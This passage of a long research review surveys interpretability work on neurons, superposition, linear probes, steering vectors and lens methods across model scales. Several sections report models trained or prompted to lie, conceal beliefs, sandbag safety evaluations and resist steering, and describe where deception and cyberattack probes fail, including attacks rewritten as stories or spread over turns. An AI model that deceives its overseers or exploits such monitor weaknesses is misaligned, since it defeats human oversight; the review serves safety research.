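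From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

These figures depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata includes these weak responses as offshoots and warns against taking any single cleanliness score too literally. Counting positive and negative poles separately also gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons. A neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative has two clean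 poles but is polysemantic as a whole.

More importantly, Cammarata proposes that features share a neuron because the neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things during training, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. Under superposition, by contrast, the network groups features because they seldom occur together, so the grouping is arbitrary. In Cammarata's example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, even though "diy" connects them.

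Gong, Lai and colleagues offer some independent support in *Signal in the Noise*. They found that the odd combinations of concepts in one model's polysemantic features recur in models with other architectures and training, which would be surprising if the combinations were arbitrary. But they still attribute the combinations to superposition and say the associations are not fully intelligible. It is also easy to invent a chain of associations between almost any two concepts after the fact. Watching neurons during training, as Cammarata did, is a better check, and correctly predicting a neuron's next offshoot would be better still.

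Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1, whose messy last layer he blames on an architecture that trained deep layers badly and on weak tools that made the layer look messier than it was. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

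This contradicts the usual prediction that a network short of capacity will start mixing features. It is also directly relevant to scaling, because few other studies have followed neurons in one architecture over such a wide range. But these networks are image classifiers, and the person making the argument also judged what counted as interpretable.

Other evidence from vision fits less well. In the studies by Zimmermann and colleagues, people found units in the newest designs slightly harder to interpret than InceptionV1's, and an automated interpretability score was lower for better classifiers. If better architectures had made neurons clearer as a side effect, both results should have been the opposite. They don't refute the idea, though, because Colin and colleagues showed that the human task was flawed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*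 found that neurons describe AlexNet less well than principal components do, but AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata would expect an early architecture to do badly.

Cammarata now thinks the original examples have ordinary explanations. The neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In the example where a car detector fed into dog neurons, he says that no later neuron reads that combination back out, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

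The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took an interest in the work behind the essay while his company was discussing whether to acquire Goodfire or partner with it. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because someone can identify a neuron's main function without knowing how the model uses it together with a million others.

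### Testing the neurons of a larger model

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. Its first author, Curt Tigges, had also led the earlier comparison of circuits across the Pythia models. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any token. In each layer, a router picks a few small MLP blocks, called experts, from a large set. One further expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

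The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. Loss rose by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to only about 2.06. As with SAEs, though, a small rise in loss can correspond to a substantial amount of training compute.

The researchers then asked how many functions each neuron has. Besides collecting the texts that activate a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. This distinguishes a neuron that does the same thing in varied contexts from one that does several things. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had several, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare tornado mode.

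Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways.

| Test | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy | The alternative was random text |
| Simulate the neuron token by token | Repaired 73% of the damage from switching it off | Only where it was strongly active, and as a share of the damage that was possible to repair |
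| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in a corpus of 10 billion tokens | |

The 95% is the least impressive of these results. Few random passages come close to any particular neuron's subject, so a vague description can do well. Describing the Colorado neuron's subject as "American states" might still have passed, but passages about Utah would have exposed the mistake. The simulation is a harder test because it measures how well the description can replace the neuron inside the model. The written texts are also good evidence, since a wrong description would be unlikely to lead to record activations.

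OpenAI's 1.7% can't be compared directly with these figures because the explainers, the scoring and the models all changed. Goodfire also concentrated on strong activations, where it found that neurons have most of their influence. We can't tell how much of the improvement comes from larger models having clearer neurons. Running the new agents on GPT-2 XL would help settle this.

The results may also depend on the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for the neurons to be tested on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. This is a fair request, because much interpretability research aims to explain behaviour that nobody expected. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku failed on one such unusual input, text with scrambled spelling. Neurons, unlike those graphs, have no error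 terms that could hide the important step, but a description based on normal text may still be wrong for strange inputs.

### Circuits built from neurons

If neurons are useful units, researchers should be able to trace circuits through them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". They scored each neuron's effect on this preference using 300 pairs of sentences, kept the neurons with the highest scores, and held the rest at their average activations. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

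About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Holding those 200 at their average values removed nearly all of the preference, so the circuit was also nearly complete. Llama has about 459,000 neurons, and the researchers counted each one separately at every token position. Circuits made of SAE latents needed about as many units to do equally well.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs because of how neurons were measured and scored. Researchers often used the output of an MLP block as the "neuron" baseline, but the block's second matrix has already mixed the neurons together by that point. Measuring the neurons before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. For scoring, Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes in their tests, with a method that needs only one and treats each nonlinear step as linear for the given prompt.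 This closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

They also repeated Anthropic's study of cities, states and capitals. Small sets of neurons handled particular steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing them changed the model's answer. This didn't require training a transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues estimated takes thousands of GPU hours for a model of similar size. But the scoring method freezes attention patterns, as attribution graphs do, so these circuits also don't explain how those patterns form. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task, and the small number of neurons in a circuit doesn't show that each has a single meaning.

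*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines how neurons affect a model's output, as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", though from its inputs alone it would look like a classic polysemantic neuron. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

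Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found that neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron writing different concepts in different contexts. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

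### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's sparsity results all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons each model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than Goodfire's 2.9%.

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons (roughly 1.33 million, compared with 37,000), so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token.

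| Family | Sizes | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both sides can cite these figures. The number of neurons needed for a given token grows more slowly than the model, so a larger share of neurons is idle in larger models, which is what Goodfire means by sparse. But anyone who wants to examine everything a model does with a token still has about twenty times as much to read in the largest Gemma as in the smallest. For comparison, Anthropic's transcoder for Haiku had 235 active features per token, though it reproduced the model much less accurately.

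Explaining one behaviour can take far fewer neurons than explaining every prediction. A circuit of 200 could handle the choice between singular and plural verbs in Llama, presumably because most of the 286,000 neurons have no bearing on it. The high count matters most when auditors are looking for unanticipated problems, because they can't start by choosing a behaviour to explain.

The method could overcount or undercount the neurons needed. It ranks neurons by activation alone, so it may discard a weakly active neuron that has a large effect, and fewer neurons would be enough with a better ranking. But a 2.9% rise in loss sets a stronger model back by more training compute, so a standard based on compute would probably show the share of neurons needed falling less and the number rising more.

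inneratom-ai also raise two objections that are specific to mixture-of-experts models. Goodfire left the shared expert untouched, so all of its neurons stayed on. Once they count, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% implied by the headline figure. Part of that increase comes from Goodfire's procedure. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss. That is still a smaller share than any of the Gemma models needed.

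The other objection is that routing can make expert neurons look more selective than they are. These neurons look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to it. If those are mostly from computer code, its neurons have little chance to fire on poetry. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard way of grouping similar items, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's sorting. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group has not tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. The objection doesn't apply to Cammarata's estimate of 90%, which comes from a dense model with no router.

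The title of the reply claims more than its data can support. The study measures how many neurons a model needs, but Cammarata's central claim is about what each neuron does. The count doesn't settle that, because a model could use 286,000 neurons with one clear function each, or a few hundred with ten each. inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### Storing features and computing with them

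Goodfire's results do not directly contradict the toy model of superposition, which only had to compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then recover it. A transformer's residual stream does a similar job. In the largest Gemma 3, about 1.33 million neurons write to a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap. The neurons inside an MLP block differ from the residual stream because each layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, and because the neurons carry out the computation.

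Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The claim covers well-trained models at or close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need compression. Linsefors gives four reasons. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Finally, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into working parts found fewer parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If the neurons were computing more things than there are neurons, one would expect more parts, provided that the method finds them all.

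The argument about interference has some mathematics behind it. An earlier post by Linsefors, *Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*, considers packing many small circuits into one large network. Suppose the network has D neurons per layer, each circuit is d neurons wide, and z circuits are active at a time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the most circuits that can run reliably is

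T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

If each circuit has its own neurons, a network with D neurons per layer can fit D/d circuits of width d. With 20,000 neurons per layer and circuits 10 neurons wide, that is 2,000 circuits. Superposition allows about 40,000 if 10 circuits are active at once, but only about 1,600 if 50 are active, so separate neurons would then allow more circuits. The number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width.

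The limit is lower for computation because active circuits leak into inactive ones, and the leaks come back as noise in the next layer. The largest errors appear only from the second layer on, so they don't arise in a toy network with one layer of computation. However, the formula is for worst-case errors. If only the average error has to stay small, z² becomes z, and 50 active circuits would still allow about 80,000. The benefit of superposition to a real model therefore depends on how many circuits the model uses at once and how much noise it can tolerate, and nobody has measured either.

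Other theoretical work shows that a network can compute in superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a single MLP layer that checks, for every pair among m features, whether both are present. The number of neurons it needs grows roughly as m^(2/3). For 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and m^(2/3) is 100, though the actual number of neurons would be larger by constant and logarithmic factors. Elhage and colleagues had already trained a small network to compute absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

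But a construction does not show that ordinary training would produce it. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* undercuts one apparent example, a toy model that seemed to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The paper traced the model's advantage to a noisy residual stream that mixed the inputs together, and the advantage vanished without the mixing.

The disputed part of the toy-model lesson is whether MLP neurons compute more features than there are neurons. Hardly anyone disputes that the residual stream stores more features than it has dimensions. Goodfire's evidence makes heavy, arbitrary mixing in the neurons of current language models look less likely than it did in 2023. It doesn't rule out a milder form, because weak activations are the hardest to describe and are also where interference would appear. Anthropic's researchers still hold the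 older view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes neurons as polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on context.

Their paper also explains why clean neurons alone would not make a model readable. Neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream, where interference can create strong connections that are useless or even harmful. In Haiku, many connections linked pairs of transcoder features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Someone reading the weights would need to know which connections to ignore. Attention is a further problem, and Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, does not expect neurons to solve it. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam describes MLP blocks as already fairly sparse and tractable, but predicts that researchers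 will need different tools for the residual stream and attention.

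## Do linear probes and steering vectors carry over to larger models?

To make a linear probe or steering vector, a researcher chooses one property in advance, such as whether a statement is true, and looks for a single direction in the model's activations that can be used to detect or change that property. This doesn't require dividing the model into parts and describing each one, as work on neurons, latents and circuits does.

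### Reading a direction and writing one

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight for each dimension of an activation vector h:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. Researchers collect activations for labelled examples and fit w and b, usually by logistic regression. The simplest steering vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. While the model runs, researchers replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the steering.

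Suppose activations have two dimensions. Two true statements produce (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two false ones produce (1, 2) and (3, 4). A probe with w = (2, −2) and b = −1 computes 3 for both true statements and −3 for both false ones, so p is 0.95 for the true statements and 0.05 for the false ones. The mean activation is (4, 2) for true statements and (2, 3) for false ones, so v = (2, −1). Adding v to the first false activation gives (3, 1), the activation of the first true statement.

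The two directions are different, although both come from the same four points. Moving the activation (1, 2) along w to raise the probe's result from −3 to 3 means adding (1.5, −1.5), which gives (2.5, 0.5). The probe classifies this point as true, but neither true statement has an activation like it, and later layers may not treat it as the activation of a true statement.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested how well probe directions steer Llama 2. They added each direction to the activations of false statements and checked whether the model then labelled them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treats false statements like genuine true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and a logistic regression direction 0.13, although the two were about equally accurate as probes. In the 70-billion-parameter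 model, the difference nearly disappeared, with scores of 0.58 and 0.55.

Newer work also finds that the best direction for probing is often not the best for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that the best steering directions are closer to the difference of means than the best probing directions are. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B for deception and recognising high-stakes situations. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, partly because of the training data.

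A probe can also succeed on information that the model never uses, so an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. For example, the activation might contain a third number that is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, but that no later component uses. A probe could rely on that number and be right every time, yet changing it would not affect the output. Like descriptions of SAE latents, probes can score well even on an untrained network. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found that probes on such a network had a median accuracy of 65% on the residual stream and 80% on the hidden units, where guessing gives 50%.

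### Larger models are usually easier to probe

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, representations of number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion model, both kinds separated in the same direction. Probes trained on both kinds of comparison were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations in the two larger models. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent truth more abstractly, though they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with the simple statements they used.

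Negation was a known weakness of truth probes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded for all six in Llama 3.1 70B, but those models differ in generation as well as size. Performance on negation also depends on the layer probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early-layer probes were nearly perfect on simple statements but almost always wrong on their negations, while middle-layer probes handled both. Comparing a small model probed at a bad layer with a large one probed at a good layer would therefore overstate the effect of size.

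The most systematic test is by Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, who probed 20 models from five families on six tasks. They used pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label, so that a probe could not rely on general vocabulary. Their measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and they define error as 1 − AUROC. For true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, the error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, close to the curve

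error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model cuts the error by about 14%, so halving it takes a model about 23 times as large. The cut per doubling ranged from 7% to 24% across the five families. Larger models also needed far fewer labels. The smallest Qwen2.5 needed about 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its best error, and the largest needed 240.

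A curve fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Few other interpretability results allow such a forecast. The error probably fell with size partly because larger models know more. The statements include obscure facts, such as which branch of the US military Bruce Darnell served in, and a model that never learned a fact cannot represent whether it is true. But the error also fell with size on tasks that depend less on obscure facts, such as recognising harmful requests.

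Some properties improve less steadily with model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to look for information that a prompt had supplied earlier. The probes were near chance in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, worked at 1 billion, and improved little in larger models. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), a spam probe sometimes generalised better in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than in the 4-billion-parameter one.

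### Probes for deception

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, who built it for Llama 3.3 70B. It works as follows.

1. Give the model the same factual statement as its own reply under two system prompts, one telling it to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive.
2. Leave out the last five tokens, so that "The blue whale is the" could still end truthfully or falsely.
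3. Train a logistic regression probe to tell from the activations which prompt the model had.
4. On a new conversation, average the probe's scores over the reply.

The two replies are worded identically, so the probe has to pick up the intention to deceive. It generalised surprisingly well. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC above 0.96 on tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

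Apollo also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the alarm threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average token score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies on a role-playing test. The correction doesn't change the AUROC figures, which don't depend on a threshold.

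The probe also raises false alarms on fiction and harmless role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B, its average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. On one dataset, where the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew, it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained the information, but the direction learned from the original training examples did not generalise. The wording of the two system prompts accounted for about 71% of the variation between probes in both Gemma 2 9B and the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

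Probes detect lies better in larger models when the model has been told to lie. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes were no more accurate than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but 70% to 80% accurate on models above 7 billion. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. The Apollo probe scored 0.64 on Qwen3 4B and as high as 0.95 on some larger models, and scores were generally higher on more capable models.

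Cooney and colleagues then trained models to hide something. One model, for example, believed the user was a woman and used this in its translations, but denied knowing it when asked. Its written reasoning stated the belief, so the researchers could verify that the denial was a lie. On these models, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

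The Apollo probe failed partly because of its threshold, since its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe also did badly when a prompt rather than training produced the hidden belief about gender, so the kind of lie matters too. The encouraging trend with size covers only lies that researchers requested. All the models trained to lie had 27 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger ones would be easier to catch.

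### Probes in Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the more limited aim of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts and conversations. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

The standard linear probe scores every token and takes the average. It missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those hidden in very long prompts, because the other tokens dilute the attack's score. For example, if 200 tokens of an attack score 5 each and every other token scores −1, the average is 2 in a 400-token prompt but −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt.

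Taking the highest score instead solves this problem but makes false positives likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores high by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that is no longer linear. It passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest of those averages.

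| Classifier | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| One probe using the highest scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

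Another probe design handled long prompts after training on them, but this increased the resources needed for training 22-fold. The selected probe achieved similar overall error without training on long prompts.

The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as having a language model read the prompt, because Gemini has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the probe's result when it was clear and sending uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

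The selected probe had an overall error of 2.6%, but many of its separate results were worse. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, which makes sense for a service where attacks are rare. The probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. They say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

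### Moving a direction between models

Developers normally have to train a new probe for every model. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a direction found in one model could work in another. It covered all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters.

For each pair of models, the researchers ran both on the same unlabelled prompts, fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, and used it to convert directions from the first model for use in the second. One of these was the correctness direction, which is the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. The model scores each possible answer by how far its activation lies along this direction. Qwen2.5-72B's own correctness direction raised its accuracy on science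 exam questions (ARC) from 58% to 93%. A converted direction would reach about 89% if it recovered 88% of this gain.

The second set of questions, TruthfulQA, covers common misconceptions. The last column shows how accurately a probe carried over from another model tells positive film reviews from negative ones. A model's own probe is about 89.5% accurate on this task.

| Prompts used to fit the map | ARC gain recovered | TruthfulQA gain recovered | Sentiment accuracy |
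|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts from the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| School maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

The map works only for the kinds of activation it was fitted on. If activations from the fitting prompts never vary along some direction, the fitting method maps that direction to zero. The correctness direction is measured on a question followed by an answer, but the 600 ARC questions among the ordinary questions had no candidate answers. Armstrong and colleagues developed a score for how well the fitting prompts cover a direction, which needs no labels from the second model. Across thousands of runs, higher coverage was associated with better transfer.

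A direction for refusing requests also transferred well, and the size gap between the two models had little effect. This is good evidence that models of very different sizes arrange some information in similar ways. In practice, though, carrying a direction over saves only a little labelling. A carried ARC direction did about as well as one trained on 25 labelled questions in the new model, and training on 200 gave a better direction. The researchers used the correctness and sentiment directions only to read information from the models, so we don't know whether they would also steer behaviour.

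Other evidence on transferring steering vectors between models is weaker. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) discusses a study of 20 model pairs in which transferred vectors succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a model's own vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. With only five models, the advantage of transferred vectors was not statistically significant.

### Steering depends heavily on the input

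A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. If the right change for one input is (4, 0) and for another (−2, 0), the average is (1, 0), which moves the second input the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often reversed. Vectors worked better when the activation differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions, as we would expect if averaging causes these failures.

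Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the two classes were well separated. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that separation poorly predicts success and that collecting more examples helps more.

Steering can be unreliable in both small and large models. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen and found that behaviours that were hard to steer in one were usually hard to steer in the other. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the behaviour and the examples used to define it.

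Studies that vary size more widely contradict one another:

- In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of steerable concepts in Pythia rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with no gain after 2.8 billion.
- In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), steering had less effect in larger models. The study fits a curve with three constants to three models, so the exact shape means little.
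- In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter OLMo gave better results than a 32-billion one in 14 of 16 set-ups, though the difference was statistically significant in only 8.

These studies define success differently. The Pythia study measures changes in the probability of a target word, while the OLMo study also requires coherent and varied text. A large model may respond to a vector but write worse text as a result.

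Larger models may also resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic by activating SAE latents. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often. The rate is low, but this behaviour could interfere with steering that developers use for safety.

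### Why a narrower claim is easier to keep

Probes have held up better at scale than most methods that try to explain a whole computation, mainly because a probe only has to detect one property. A probe for cyberattacks doesn't need to account for the rest of the activation, so unexplained variance there does no harm. Probes also stay small. A last-token probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 3,584 weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs thousands of weights for each of its many latents. Because researchers choose the property in advance, they can label examples and measure the probe's mistakes. Google DeepMind found the failure on long prompts this way and fixed most of it without knowing how Gemini represents an attack.

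Like probing, steering involves only modest claims about how a model works, but steering vectors are still unreliable. A probe has to detect a property in activations that the model produced normally, while steering changes the activations, so its effect depends on how every later layer responds.

The advantage also shrinks when people want a probe to support a larger claim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that they add useful evidence to an audit, which a probe can do even if it detects only something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that they could justify a statement such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with 95% confidence. That would require knowing what the direction represents and whether the probe would still work on a model that had learned to conceal its goals. They consider this far out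 of reach for current methods.

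## Can a model's internal states be read out in words?

A linear probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for would rather have a description of what an activation contains. Anthropic published two methods for this in 2026. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of words, and a natural language autoencoder writes several short paragraphs. Most earlier techniques were first tested on small models, but Anthropic's main evidence for these two comes from production models. Versions for smaller open models were available from the start.

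### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the model's last step, which turns the final residual stream into token scores, and applies it at an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at that layer, norm is the normalisation step, W_U is the model's output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing.

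The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15 the top words are fillers such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the same directions as the final one. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the output matrix takes the score for "spider" from the second. An early layer writes "spider" into the first number, giving (1, 0), and a later layer adds the first number to the second, giving (1, 1). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 when applied to the early activation, although the information is there. The assumption is reasonable near the end of the model, where few changes remain, and less reasonable in earlier layers.

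One remedy is to train a correction for each layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, did this on models of up to 20 billion parameters and found the tuned lens more reliable than the logit lens. But they trained the corrections to match the model's final prediction. If activations containing "spider" usually lead to "eight", the tuned lens may learn to show "eight" at a layer where the model has computed only "spider".

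### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which replaces the trained correction with a measured one. The title refers to a theory of human consciousness, but the method doesn't depend on that theory.

1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a layer l and a token position t.
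2. Calculate how much each number in the final residual stream, at position t and every later position, would change if each number in the residual stream at layer l and position t changed slightly. These derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian.
3. Average the matrices over all pairs of positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text. This gives one matrix for each layer.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by its layer's matrix and apply the model's own output step.

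In symbols,

Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t], averaged over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ leaves the activation unchanged. In the two-number example, Jₗ has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). It turns the activation (1, 0) into (1, 1), so "spider" now gets a score of 1.

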